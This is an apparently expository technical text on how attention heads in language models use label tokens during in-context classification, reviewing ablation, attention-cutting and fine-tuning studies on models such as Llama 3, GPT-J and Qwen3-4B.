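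The part of the margin that follows the demonstrations was also larger with natural labels. It was 2.87 nats, while the whole margin with invented labels was about 1.6 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to additional heads that can copy a familiar word but contribute little when the label is "foo". The number of heads that matter therefore depends on the labels, even if the texts and the model stay the same.

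Along with knowledge from pretraining, the residual stream carries information from the prompt's punctuation and formatting directly to the output. Cho and colleagues point out that this information can favour one label for no good reason. On SST-2, they replaced the colon before each label with other tokens. Tokens whose vectors favoured "positive" over "negative" in the output shifted the final predictions in the same direction. This direct route can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it.

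### Copying from earlier answer positions

A language model predicts the next token at every position, including the colons inside the demonstrations. In the example prompt, three labelled reviews come before the colon at position 79. The model can use them to predict the label of the fourth review, as it later does for the fifth.

A head at position 100 could copy such a prediction from position 79 instead of the label from position 80. Cho and colleagues call this shortcut induction. It would use the labels indirectly, through the prediction at position 79, but neither label mass nor CLA at position 100 would include it.

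The evidence for this route is modest. When Cho and colleagues blocked attention between the colons in every layer, accuracy fell by 1.56 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.30 points when they blocked only the first quarter of the layers, and by 0.75 when they blocked the first half. They didn't report a comparison with blocking an equal number of random connections for this test. The label tokens were also still available, so the model could have made up for part of the loss.

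### Heads that read the query

A model needs information about the query's content to choose the right label, and the heads that extract this information attend to the query text. The answer can depend on these heads even if their attention to the label tokens is close to zero.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue told task-recognition heads (which identify the possible labels) from task-learning heads (which help to choose the right one) by what the heads write, without using their attention:

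- A head's task-recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the labels' output vectors. (A label's output vector is the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit.)
- The task-learning score measures how far the head favours the correct label over the wrong ones, divided by the task-recognition score. It is high if most of what the head writes about the labels separates the right one from the rest.

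The division means that a head with a tiny output can have a high task-learning score. To find out whether the top-scoring heads matter, Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of each kind, about 30 heads in Llama 3 8B, on seven datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. Unlike Cho and colleagues, they also recorded how often the model's answer was one of the labels at all:

| Heads removed | Answers that are one of the labels | Effect on accuracy |
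|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | – |
| Top task-recognition heads | About 20% | Can't exceed about 20% |
| Top task-learning heads | About 90% | Falls by about 30 points |

These larger groups showed the same attention pattern as the two top heads on the SST-2 prompt. The task-recognition heads had a larger label mass than the task-learning heads or random heads, but even theirs was small.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the heads by label mass alone, which is how they identify induction heads. The top 10% of heads in this ranking had an average rank in the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the top 50% for task learning, which is what randomly chosen heads would average. High label mass was therefore associated with recognising the possible labels, but hardly at all with favouring the correct one.

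Attention to labels still matters for accuracy. Without the task-recognition heads, four out of five answers weren't labels, so they were wrong whatever information the model had about the query. The drop in accuracy might be much smaller in an experiment that compares only the permitted labels.

The role of the task-learning heads is less clear. They might use knowledge from pretraining to map a favourable review directly to the word "positive", or they might prepare information about the query that other heads use to look up a label. Two further tests support the second possibility. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the task-learning heads still lowered accuracy, although writing "positive" would no longer have helped. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but not the labels, removing the same heads made little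 difference. If those heads mapped the query directly to a familiar label, they should still have worked on the scrambled prompts, and removing them should have lowered accuracy. However, accuracy on those prompts may already have been too low to fall much further.

Gao and Gao found more direct evidence of this kind of preparation in Qwen3-4B. Two heads, 22:10 and 23:26, write the query's class into the residual stream at the answer position, and reader heads in later layers use it to form their query vectors. Replacing the two heads' outputs with those from a prompt whose query belonged to the other class produced 40% of the effect of changing the query itself. Removing the two heads one at a time worsened performance by 0.12 and 0.14 nats, more than removing any single reader did.

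Less prominent heads that attend little to the labels also contribute. Removing four of them, including 20:5, 23:25 and 27:12, lowered the margin by 0.25 nats with rare words as labels and by 0.12 nats with labels such as "foo". Removing random groups of four raised the margin by 0.03 nats.

### How the explanations fit together

Which explanation matters most depends on the labels. If the labels are invented, pretraining provides no information about which one is right, so the model has to get that information from the demonstrations. The experiments on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B are good evidence that many weakly selective heads together get it from there. They also show that these heads depend on one another and on heads that attend to the query.

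Cho and colleagues used ordinary words as labels on all six datasets, which makes the model less dependent on the demonstrations. Low label mass is then less surprising, because a model can get many of the answers right without the labels in the prompt. Shortcut induction may add a little, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it accounts for much of the accuracy.

The evidence that models rely on many heads, each attending weakly to the labels, comes mainly from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, whereas Cho and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 70B. A few strong heads could matter more in the larger model. Head 32 in layer 31 seems to attend substantially to correct labels on nearly every SST-2 prompt that contains any. Cho and colleagues blocked attention between types of token instead of removing selected heads, so their results don't show how much the answer depends on this head.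 Removing it alone, and then together with the other heads that pass the threshold for correct labels, would test this directly.

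## Can attention to labels predict which answer the model will give?

If the model takes its answer from the labels it attends to, high attention to "negative" should coincide with the answer "negative", even when the true label is positive. CLA is only an indirect test of this, because it measures attention to the true label whatever the model answers.

Suppose the model wrongly answers "negative" to the fifth review, and a head has put 0.54 of its attention on the "negative" tokens and 0.06 on the "positive" ones. The head's CLA is only 0.1, even though it attends more to the label the model chose. The same formula gives 0.9 if the model's answer is used in place of the true label.

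The two versions also give different averages. In a two-class task where the model is right 70% of the time, a head that always gives 90% of its label attention to the model's answer has an average CLA of 0.66 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A head that always gives 90% to the true label has a CLA of 0.9, but on average only 66% of its label attention goes to the model's answer. The first head predicts the model's answer better, even though its CLA is lower.

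### A test on GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, compared attention with the models' own answers. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on texts from SST-2, TREC, AGNews and EmoC (dialogues sorted by emotion). Each prompt had one demonstration per class, and they ran 1,000 queries per dataset with five random seeds.

In each layer, they added up the attention that all heads pay from the answer position to each label token, to get one score per class. They then used AUC-ROC to measure how well these scores predict the model's answers. For the class "positive", AUC-ROC is the probability that the label "positive" receives more attention in a random prompt the model answers with "positive" than in a random prompt it answers with another label. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

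Averaged over the four datasets, the AUC-ROC came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both models. Two demonstrations per class gave similar results. Wang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-33B on SST-2 with the labels "A" and "B", using eight demonstrations per class. The model had to learn what these labels meant from the demonstrations, since nothing in pretraining links "A" to praise of a film. It was right 83.0% of the time, and its answers were again more closely related to attention in its deep layers than in its early layers.

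An AUC-ROC of 0.8 indicates a fairly loose relationship. If a task has two equally common answers and the scores for each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best cut-off predicts 72% of the answers.

The statistic is also unaffected by a constant preference for one label. Suppose a layer gives attention of 0.03 to "positive" and 0.05 to "negative" whenever the model answers "positive", and 0.01 and 0.07 whenever it answers "negative". The AUC-ROC is 1 because "positive" always gets more attention when it is the answer than when it isn't. But "negative" gets more attention than "positive" on every prompt, so predicting the label with the most attention would miss every "positive" answer.

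Comparing attention with the model's answers rather than the true labels matters a lot on EmoC. GPT2-XL answered only 15% of those queries correctly, so attention that followed its answers perfectly would favour the true label on just 15% of them.

Wang and colleagues also added up how far each layer's AUC-ROC exceeded 0.5, starting from the first layer, and interpreted the running total as the layers' contribution to the prediction. Most of the total comes from the middle and later layers. However, this is a sum of correlations, so two layers that carry the same information both add to the total, even if only one of them affects the answer.

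The original AUC-ROC test covered only label words. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) applies the test to both label tokens and ordinary text, in models fine-tuned to rate the safety of scenes. The values were above 0.7 in most layers for both. The task is not in-context classification, but the result suggests that a high AUC-ROC doesn't by itself show that label tokens have a special role.

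Wang and colleagues also tested whether the similarity of label tokens' key vectors predicts which labels the model confuses. Two labels with similar key vectors should get similar attention whatever the query, so the model might confuse them. On TREC, they measured the distances between the labels' key vectors in GPT2-XL, along the ten directions in which the query vectors vary most. "Description" and "Entity" were the closest pair by this measure, and also the pair that the model confused most. For the other pairs, the evidence is a visual comparison of two heatmaps.

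### From one head's attention to a predicted output

AUC-ROC only ranks prompts. In an appendix to *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues tried to predict the probability of each label from a single head, using the softmax score described earlier. With $A_l$ for the head's total attention to label $l$ and $n$ for the number of tokens in the prompt, it is

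$$\hat{o}_l = \frac{e^{n A_l}}{\sum_{l'} e^{n A_{l'}}}$$

They compared this prediction with the model's real output $o$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $m_l$ for the average of $\hat{o}_l$ and $o_l$, it is

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_l \hat{o}_l \ln\frac{\hat{o}_l}{m_l} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_l o_l \ln\frac{o_l}{m_l}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if they don't overlap at all.

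Cho and colleagues used SST-5 for this test because its five classes make the frequency of each label in the prompt matter less. In each layer, they kept only the five heads with the lowest divergence, since not all heads are induction heads. These heads predicted the output better than a random baseline. They did worse when the correct label was missing from the demonstrations, but still beat the baseline.

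Choosing the heads by their results makes the prediction look better than it is, as it does for the best-head CLA. If a layer's 64 heads differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the lowest five would average about 1.8 standard deviations below the layer's mean.

A low divergence can also come from a head that ignores the labels. Such a head predicts 0.2 for each of the five classes, which is close to the output of an undecided model. The table compares three invented heads for two possible outputs:

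| Head's attention to labels | Undecided output (0.6, others 0.1) | Confident output (0.96, others 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Strong, all on the model's answer | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Strong, all on another label | 0.53 | 0.67 |

For the undecided output, the idle head has a lower divergence than the head that picks out the model's answer. SST-5's grades are easy to confuse, so undecided outputs are probably common there, and some of the five selected heads may barely attend to labels. Their label mass would show whether they do.

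### When the answer isn't among the labels

If a label doesn't appear in the demonstrations, its $A_l$ is zero, so the formula gives it a lower probability than any label that does appear and can never predict it as the answer. Yet Llama 3 8B correctly answered a third of the prompts that lacked the right label, and no head's label attention could have predicted those answers.

The formula clearly fails on the "Michael Jordan" prompt, which has no athlete in its demonstrations. Attention to the prompt's labels is very weak, so the formula predicts a probability close to 0.25 for each of the four professions that Cho and colleagues compared, but Llama 3 70B gave "Athlete" a probability of 1.00.

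Knowledge from pretraining explains much of this, since the model gave "Athlete" a probability of 0.89 without any demonstrations, with "Politician" second at 0.06. The demonstrations also helped, raising the probability of "Athlete" to at least 0.995 (reported as 1.00) and multiplying its odds by more than twenty. Since they didn't include that label, perhaps they made it clear that the answer should be a profession, or helped the model to interpret the name. Cho and colleagues conclude that a different process may be at work when the correct label is missing. The example covers one prompt and one layer, so it can't show how common such cases are.

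### Heads for "foo" and heads for "bar"

A model can't rely on pretraining in this way if the labels are arbitrary. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used "foo" and "bar" as labels for five datasets of news, reviews, financial sentences and hate speech. They tested GPT-J and Llama-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

They looked for important heads in two ways. In the first, they set each head's parameters to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. In the second, they converted the residual stream into probabilities before and after adding the head's output, to see how much the head raises the log-probability of the answer. In each model, six heads ranked in the top ten by both methods for the answer "foo" and six others for "bar". They call these fooheads and barheads. Disabling either group had the following effect on accuracy:

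| Model | Heads disabled | Correct answer "foo" | Correct answer "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-7B | Six fooheads | Almost 0% | 99.2% |
| Llama-7B | Six barheads | 99.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | None | 81.4% | 94.1% |
| GPT-J | Six fooheads | 10.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-J | Six barheads | 98.9% | 51.4% |

Yu and Ananiadou summarise this as a fall in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% after intervening in twelve heads, about 1% of the total. The 24.4% matches the average of the four cells in which they disabled the heads for the correct answer, so each of those tests disabled six heads, not twelve. The models also favoured the other label rather than guessing. Without its fooheads, Llama-7B answered "bar" almost every time, so it was still right on about 50% of the prompts across both halves of the table.

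To see how attention changes with the answer, they exchanged the two labels throughout the prompt. The table shows average attention in Llama-7B. The last column applies the percentage changes that they report to the values before the exchange:

| Heads | Attention to | Correct answer "foo" | Correct answer "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooheads | "foo" | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Fooheads | "bar" | 0.05 | 0.11 |
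| Barheads | "foo" | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Barheads | "bar" | 0.20 | 0.37 |

When the correct answer changes from "foo" to "bar", attention in both groups shifts from "foo" toward "bar". Even then, the fooheads give "foo" about five times as much attention as "bar". The label that gets the most attention therefore indicates the answer in the barheads, at least on average, but not in the fooheads.

The barheads' attention nevertheless predicts their effect poorly. When the answer is "foo", they attend mostly to "foo" tokens but still push the model towards "bar", because what they copy from "bar" tokens strongly favours "bar". What they copy from "foo" tokens hardly affects the choice between the labels.

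Yu and Ananiadou propose that the query and key matrices of these heads measure how similar the query text is to each demonstration, while the value and output matrices extract the label. They attribute the change in answers mainly to the shift in attention, because the strength of the label information at each token didn't change to match.

The position of the labels could also explain the shift in attention. In these prompts, the last two demonstrations always belong to the query's class and the first two never do, so exchanging the labels moves "foo" farther from the query as well as attaching it to the other class. A model that always repeated the last label would also score 100% on these prompts. Accuracy depended heavily on the order of the demonstrations. Across four orders, its standard deviation was 0.22 to 0.42 in Llama-7B and 0.27 to 0.45 in GPT-J, depending on the dataset. The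 standard deviation would be 0.50 if accuracy were 100% in two orders and 0% in the other two.

### Why models favour frequent and recent labels

Language models tend to answer with the label that is most common in the demonstrations (majority-label bias, or frequency bias) or the one nearest to the query (recency bias). If attention to labels drives the answer, that attention should show both biases.

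Yu and Ananiadou explain majority-label bias by the softmax, through which every additional "bar" in the prompt adds to the total attention on "bar" and takes some away from "foo". When they removed one of two "foo" demonstrations, attention to "foo" fell in the fooheads and attention to "bar" rose in the barheads.

A head can therefore give the wrong label more total attention even when its logits are higher for the correct one. If the wrong label is $r$ times as common as the correct one, the correct label gets more attention only if its logit advantage $D$ is above $\ln r$, which is 0.69 for $r = 2$ and 1.10 for $r = 3$. A head with $D = 0.3$, typical of the readers in Qwen3-4B, gives the correct label 57% of its label attention when the classes are balanced, but only 40% when the wrong label is twice as common.

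Cho and colleagues attribute the bias to heads that treat all labels alike, which would give the correct label only 33% in the same prompt. The two explanations are compatible but differ on where most of the bias comes from. Disabling the unselective heads should remove most of the bias, with little loss of accuracy on balanced prompts, if those heads cause it, but much of the bias should remain if selective heads are also biased. Neither study ran this test. Blocking attention to the labels raised accuracy when the correct label was missing. That result fits both explanations, because even a selective head can copy only wrong labels when the correct one is missing.

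Yu and Ananiadou tried to reduce the bias by amplifying what the twelve heads copy from the rarer label. Removing a demonstration then changed accuracy by 29.1% less in Llama-7B and 14.9% less in GPT-J, although on the financial sentences it changed GPT-J's accuracy more than before. Much of the bias remained, so either the correction was too weak or the bias also has other sources.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026), a study of six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, reports that accuracy fell to 12% or less in the extreme case where all demonstrations had the same label. With nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the set of nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Knowing which labels appear in the prompt can therefore reveal a lot about the output without measuring attention. The models' behaviour is also the opposite of what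 happened with "Michael Jordan", so a missing label doesn't always lead a model to fall back on what it knows.

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the positional information that enters the attention logits. When they removed it from the twelve heads, attention to nearby labels fell and attention to distant ones rose. The standard deviation of attention across different orders dropped by 40.1% in Llama-7B and 37.7% in GPT-J, but the standard deviation of accuracy dropped by only 23.4% and 10.6%. Position in these heads therefore explains only part of the bias. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that earlier layers cause some of the rest, which fits Cho and colleagues' finding that texts close together in the prompt have more similar vectors.

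Individual heads can differ sharply in how they attend to labels. In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2 7B on 40 SST-2 queries, with one positive and one negative demonstration. Head 29 always attended more to the last demonstration, even after the researchers reversed the order. Head 19 divided its attention about equally between the two on average, but on 35 of the 40 queries it attended more to the demonstration with the correct label.

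In newer models, a recency bias in attention may not appear in the answers. In Qwen3-4B, the brakes counter the readers' bias toward recent labels. Gao and Gao found that the two effects roughly cancel on average with twelve demonstrations. With six, the brakes have the stronger effect and the model leans away from the most recent label, so a prediction based on the readers' attention would get the direction of the bias wrong.

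### When attention predicts the answer well

Attention to labels is most likely to predict the answer when the demonstrations include the label the model will choose and the meanings of the label words don't favour one label over another. Familiar words can bias the answer independently of attention. Zhou and colleagues found that the feed-forward networks of Llama-2 7B favour "positive" over "negative" even without a prompt. The preference for "good" over "bad" was stronger, and the model's answers without demonstrations were skewed in the same direction.

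Comparing different queries after the same demonstrations also helps, because the label counts and positions stay fixed and a change in attention is more likely to reflect the query. Wang and colleagues found values near 0.8 in this comparison. Predicting the answer to a single prompt from the most attended label is harder, as the fooheads show.

The best heads for predicting the model's answer may depend on the dataset. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues compared the top heads across seven datasets. The heads that identify the possible labels and the heads with high label mass both overlapped more between datasets than the heads that favour the correct label.

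Researchers don't seem to have repeated Wang and colleagues' test on a recent model with heads chosen in advance. They would choose the heads and estimate the direction of their effects on one set of queries, then predict the model's answers on another. The predictions should be more accurate than two simple guesses, the most common label in the demonstrations and the answer the model gives without any demonstrations.

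## Does attention to label tokens cause the answer?

A model can attend to "positive" and answer "positive" without the attention causing the answer. Suppose an early layer already represents the fifth review as praise. That representation could raise the probability of "positive" directly and also make later heads attend to the "positive" tokens. The attention would then match the answer even if those heads contributed nothing to it.

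Researchers test this by changing the attention or removing the attention heads and checking whether the answer changes. Their experiments show that attention to labels affects the answer, sometimes for the worse, and that the demonstrations also influence it in other ways.

### Cutting the connections to the labels

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho and colleagues set the attention scores from the answer position to the label tokens to zero in every head. In the example prompt, position 100 could then copy nothing from positions 20, 40, 60 and 80, but it could still attend to everything else. With the cut in all layers, accuracy changed as follows:

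| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations, nothing cut | 68.55% | 65.27% |
| Four demonstrations, labels cut off | 58.33% | 59.35% |
| No demonstrations | 50.65% | 60.99% |

In Llama, cutting the label connections lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while cutting the same number of random connections lowered it by 0.06 points. The demonstrations had added 17.9 points to Llama's accuracy, so cutting the label connections removed more than half of that gain, leaving 7.7 points.

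The remaining benefit must reach the answer indirectly. The line break at position 21 can attend to the label next to it, and position 100 can still attend to the line break. The words of the query can also attend to the labels and pass on that information. The 10.2 points therefore measure only the effect of attending to the labels directly from the last position.

Demonstrations may also help without their labels, by improving how the model represents the next text. Cho and colleagues compared the vectors at the colons with those from BGE M3, a separate model built to represent the meaning of texts. The more demonstrations came before a text, the better the two sets of vectors agreed on which texts were similar.

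Falcon's accuracy fell 1.6 points below its level without demonstrations. That difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from about 3,000 prompts. The cut seems to have removed all the benefit of the demonstrations in this model, but that benefit was only 4.3 points.

The random cuts are a weak control. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 connections per head, and only 100 of them start from the answer position. If the four random connections came from anywhere in the prompt, as the description suggests, all four would usually miss the answer position. A stricter control would cut the answer position off from four other tokens, such as the line breaks.

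### Prompts without the correct label

When none of the demonstrations had the correct label, the same cut instead raised accuracy from 33.4% to 56.4% for Llama and from 27.4% to 56.7% for Falcon.

This gain is better evidence of causation than the loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts, because almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy, but damage rarely raises it by 23 points. The gain makes sense if the model had been copying wrong labels and the cut stopped it.

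Cho and colleagues also made the cut in only some of the layers, starting from the bottom. The table shows the change in Llama's accuracy in percentage points:

| Layers with the cut | All prompts | Prompts without the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −5.1 | +2.1 |
| Lowest half | −10.0 | +2.1 |
| Lowest three quarters | −11.4 | +5.4 |
| All | −10.2 | +23.0 |

Attention to labels in the top quarter of the layers matters a lot, because extending the cut to those layers adds 17.6 points when the correct label is missing (last column). The effect isn't visible in the middle column, which averages over all prompts and so combines gains on some with losses on others.

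We can estimate the loss on prompts that do contain the correct label. With balanced classes, about 26% of all prompts lack it. If the cut changes accuracy by 22.95 points on those prompts and by $x$ on the rest, then

$$0.26 \times 22.95 + 0.74\,x = -10.22$$

and $x$ is about −22. Attending to the labels would then be worth twice as much on these prompts as the published average suggests. The estimate is rough, because the datasets differ in how often the correct label is missing. If most of the gain came from the two-class datasets, where this is rare, the loss would be closer to 14 points.

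The same calculation gives Llama an accuracy of about 81% before the cut when the correct label is in the prompt, compared with 33% when it isn't. After the cut, the figures are about 59% and 56%, so the presence of the correct label hardly affects accuracy once the last position can't attend to the labels. Falcon shows the same pattern, with about 60% and 57% after the cut. Information about which labels the prompt contains can reach the answer by several routes, but most of it seems to come through the last position's direct attention to the labels.

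A different cut shows how strong the copying can be. When Cho and colleagues cut off the demonstrations' colons from the texts before them, Llama's accuracy on prompts without the correct label fell to 2%. They suggest that the model then cannot distinguish the colons, so it copies a label from the prompt regardless of the text. Llama could have classified about half of the texts correctly without demonstrations, so the copying must have overridden much of what it learned in pretraining.

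One result fits the proposed mechanism less well. If heads find the right label through the content that each label token copies from its colon, cutting that connection should lower the score a lot, but Llama's score fell by only 3.4 points. The label tokens might instead get the content directly from the review. Cho and colleagues argue against this because cutting the colons off from the texts lowers the score so much, but that leaves unexplained why cutting the label tokens off from the colons has such a small effect.

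### Hiding the rest of the demonstrations

The labels may also need other tokens around them to be useful. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* by hiding parts of the demonstrations from every token of the query, so that information from those parts couldn't reach the answer indirectly through the query's own words.

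They divided the demonstrations into template tokens (such as "Answer:" and line breaks), stopwords (mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and content. The labels always stayed visible. The experiment therefore can't show how much the labels contribute, but it can show whether they are enough. Average accuracy, calculated from the published changes, was:

| Visible besides the labels | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
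|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 37.9% | 39.2% | 49.5% |
| Stopwords | 59.4% | 62.9% | 77.9% |
| Template | 67.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 70.7% | 73.6% | 80.2% |
| (No demonstrations or labels) | 36.0% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

When only the labels and the content were visible, the demonstrations barely helped the smallest Llama model and made the other two worse. On AGNews, both Llama models were right less than 1% of the time. Guessing among the labels would give 25%, so they were probably answering with words that weren't labels.

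The model may use the colon before a label to predict that a label comes next. The colon also holds a summary of the preceding text, which would explain why the models lost so little performance when they could see the template but not the content. Removing the heads that recognise the possible labels had a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, most of whose answers were then not labels.

Bai and colleagues also report a loss of 23 to 34 points when they hid the template but left stopwords and content visible. But in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset in the main table, the accuracy matches the accuracy with content alone to the last decimal. Stopwords made a big difference elsewhere, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

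### Removing induction heads

Cutting a connection in every head shows that the connection matters, but not which heads use it. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked heads by the original induction-head test, which uses repeated random tokens. They then removed the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama 3 8B, by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text.

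In a second version, they kept these heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that come right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. At the last colon in the prompt, the blocked tokens are the labels.

The models had to label letter sequences "Foo" if they repeat a pair, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In another task, the two labels stood for pairs of word types, such as a fruit and an animal. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was:

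| Change to the model | Letters, Llama 3 8B | Letters, InternLM2-20B | Word pairs, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% removed | 59.7% | 73.4% | 96.2% |
| Pattern blocked in top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% | 97.3% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% removed | 51.5% | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Pattern blocked in top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 82.2% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% | 98.3% |

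On the letter task in Llama, blocking the attention pattern in 1% of heads hurt performance about four fifths as much as removing those heads. This suggests that the heads matter largely because of where they attend.

In InternLM2, blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on this pattern to work properly. The blocking method may also have contributed. They set the logits of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax redistributes their share among the other tokens. If a head had a label mass of 0.60, blocking would make its scores on all other tokens 2.5 times as large, and it would copy that much more from them. A head with an average output might do less harm.

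The blocked pattern covers the answer position, the tokens after earlier line breaks and colons, and, in the word tasks, the second word of each pair. Some of the damage could therefore come from disrupting how the model processes the demonstrations, before it looks up any label.

For ordinary classification, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations helped compared with none. On SUBJ, a dataset of sentences labelled subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama reduced this benefit by 64%, while removing random heads reduced it by 12%. On SST-2, removing the top heads made the model do worse than it did without demonstrations. When the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", removing these heads lowered accuracy by about 20% on each of the three datasets where Llama had been above chance. Crosbie and Shutova didn't block the attention pattern on these datasets, so the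 evidence that the heads work by attending to labels comes only from the artificial tasks.

### Function-vector heads

The heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may have mattered for another reason. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task. For example, if the demonstrations pair words with their opposites, a function-vector head's output would lead later layers to produce the opposite of whatever word is in the query.

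To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Because the inserted output is an average over many prompts, it contains no information about this query. A high score means that the head's output specifies the task, and the model must still compute the answer from the query.

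Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing many heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

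When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. They conclude that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, may have attributed the effects of function-vector heads to induction heads.

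The blocking experiment is harder to explain this way, because it left the heads in place and changed only what they could attend to. But a function-vector head may need to attend to the labels to form its summary, and blocking that attention would then disable the head too.

This also limits what the comparison shows about label tokens. Yin and Steinhardt chose their induction heads by attention on repeated random tokens and their function-vector heads by effect, so heads of either kind could have high or low label mass. They also describe the correct output as "not part of the model's prompt". If that means the word never occurs in the demonstrations, no head could have copied it from there. With film reviews, the right label is usually in the prompt.

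The result also depended on how they measured in-context learning. When they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the drop in prediction error over the course of a text, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads seem to help predict ordinary text, even where they add little to few-shot accuracy.

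### Heads that copy false labels

Heads that copy from labels are easiest to see when the labels are wrong. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models demonstrations with false labels and found heads in late layers that attend to these labels and copy them. Removing the heads made the false demonstrations less harmful. This agrees with the results of cutting connections in Llama 3 8B, where attention to labels in the top quarter of the layers caused most of the harm on prompts without the correct label.

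### Training heads to attend to the correct labels

If attention to labels causes the answer, more attention to the correct ones should make the model more accurate. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, tried to bring this about by training. Their method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning, ignores the model's answer and calculates the loss from the attention scores at the answer position. If $\mathcal{L}^-$ is the set of wrong label positions, the loss for one head is

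$$\text{loss} = A \sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}^-} a_i + B \sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}^+} (1 - a_i)$$

The first term penalises attention to wrong labels, and the second falls as attention to correct labels rises. $A$ starts at 0.5 and $B$ at 1, and the program adjusts them during training so that the number of heads that count towards the loss stays stable.

For the head that gives 0.27 to each "positive" token and 0.03 to each "negative" one, the loss starts at $0.5 \times 0.06 + 2 \times 0.73$, or 1.49. The lowest possible value is 1, which the head reaches if all its attention falls on the two "positive" tokens. Unlike CLA, the loss depends on how much attention the labels receive as well as how the head divides it among them.

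The method skips every head whose label mass is at or below $k/(k + \log n)$, for $k$ demonstrations and $n$ tokens. With the natural logarithm, this threshold is 0.46 for the example prompt, more than twice the 0.20 that the earlier study by Cho and colleagues required of an induction head. A head with 0.15 of its attention on the correct labels and 0.15 on the wrong ones would have a loss of zero, so training wouldn't directly push its attention towards the correct labels.

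Training changes only the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it adjusts where the heads attend. After 32 training steps on 512 prompts per dataset, average accuracy over eight datasets had risen in all nine models. Three of them were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 50.1% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75.3% | 79.6% |

The gains varied a lot between datasets. Llama 3 8B improved from 62.3% to 92.7% on SUBJ but stayed at about 93% on MR, a dataset of film reviews.

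Cho, Luo and colleagues regard the gains as strong evidence for the importance of induction heads. The gains suggest that a model can turn attention to the correct labels into correct answers, since the training never rewarded the answers themselves. But they don't show that the model got its answers this way before that training.

A head can attend to the correct label only if the model represents which class the query belongs to. The training prompts come with the true labels, so Llama may have learned from them what counts as a subjective sentence. The loss can also change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in earlier layers, which may improve how the model processes the query. Better information about the query could then reach the answer without passing through the labels.

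Accuracy on other datasets supports this explanation. Qwen2.5 32B fell from 75.3% to 65.0% on datasets not used in the training, where a stronger general ability to find the right label should have helped. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers gave it higher accuracy on the training datasets (82.1%) and slightly lower accuracy on the others (62.2%).

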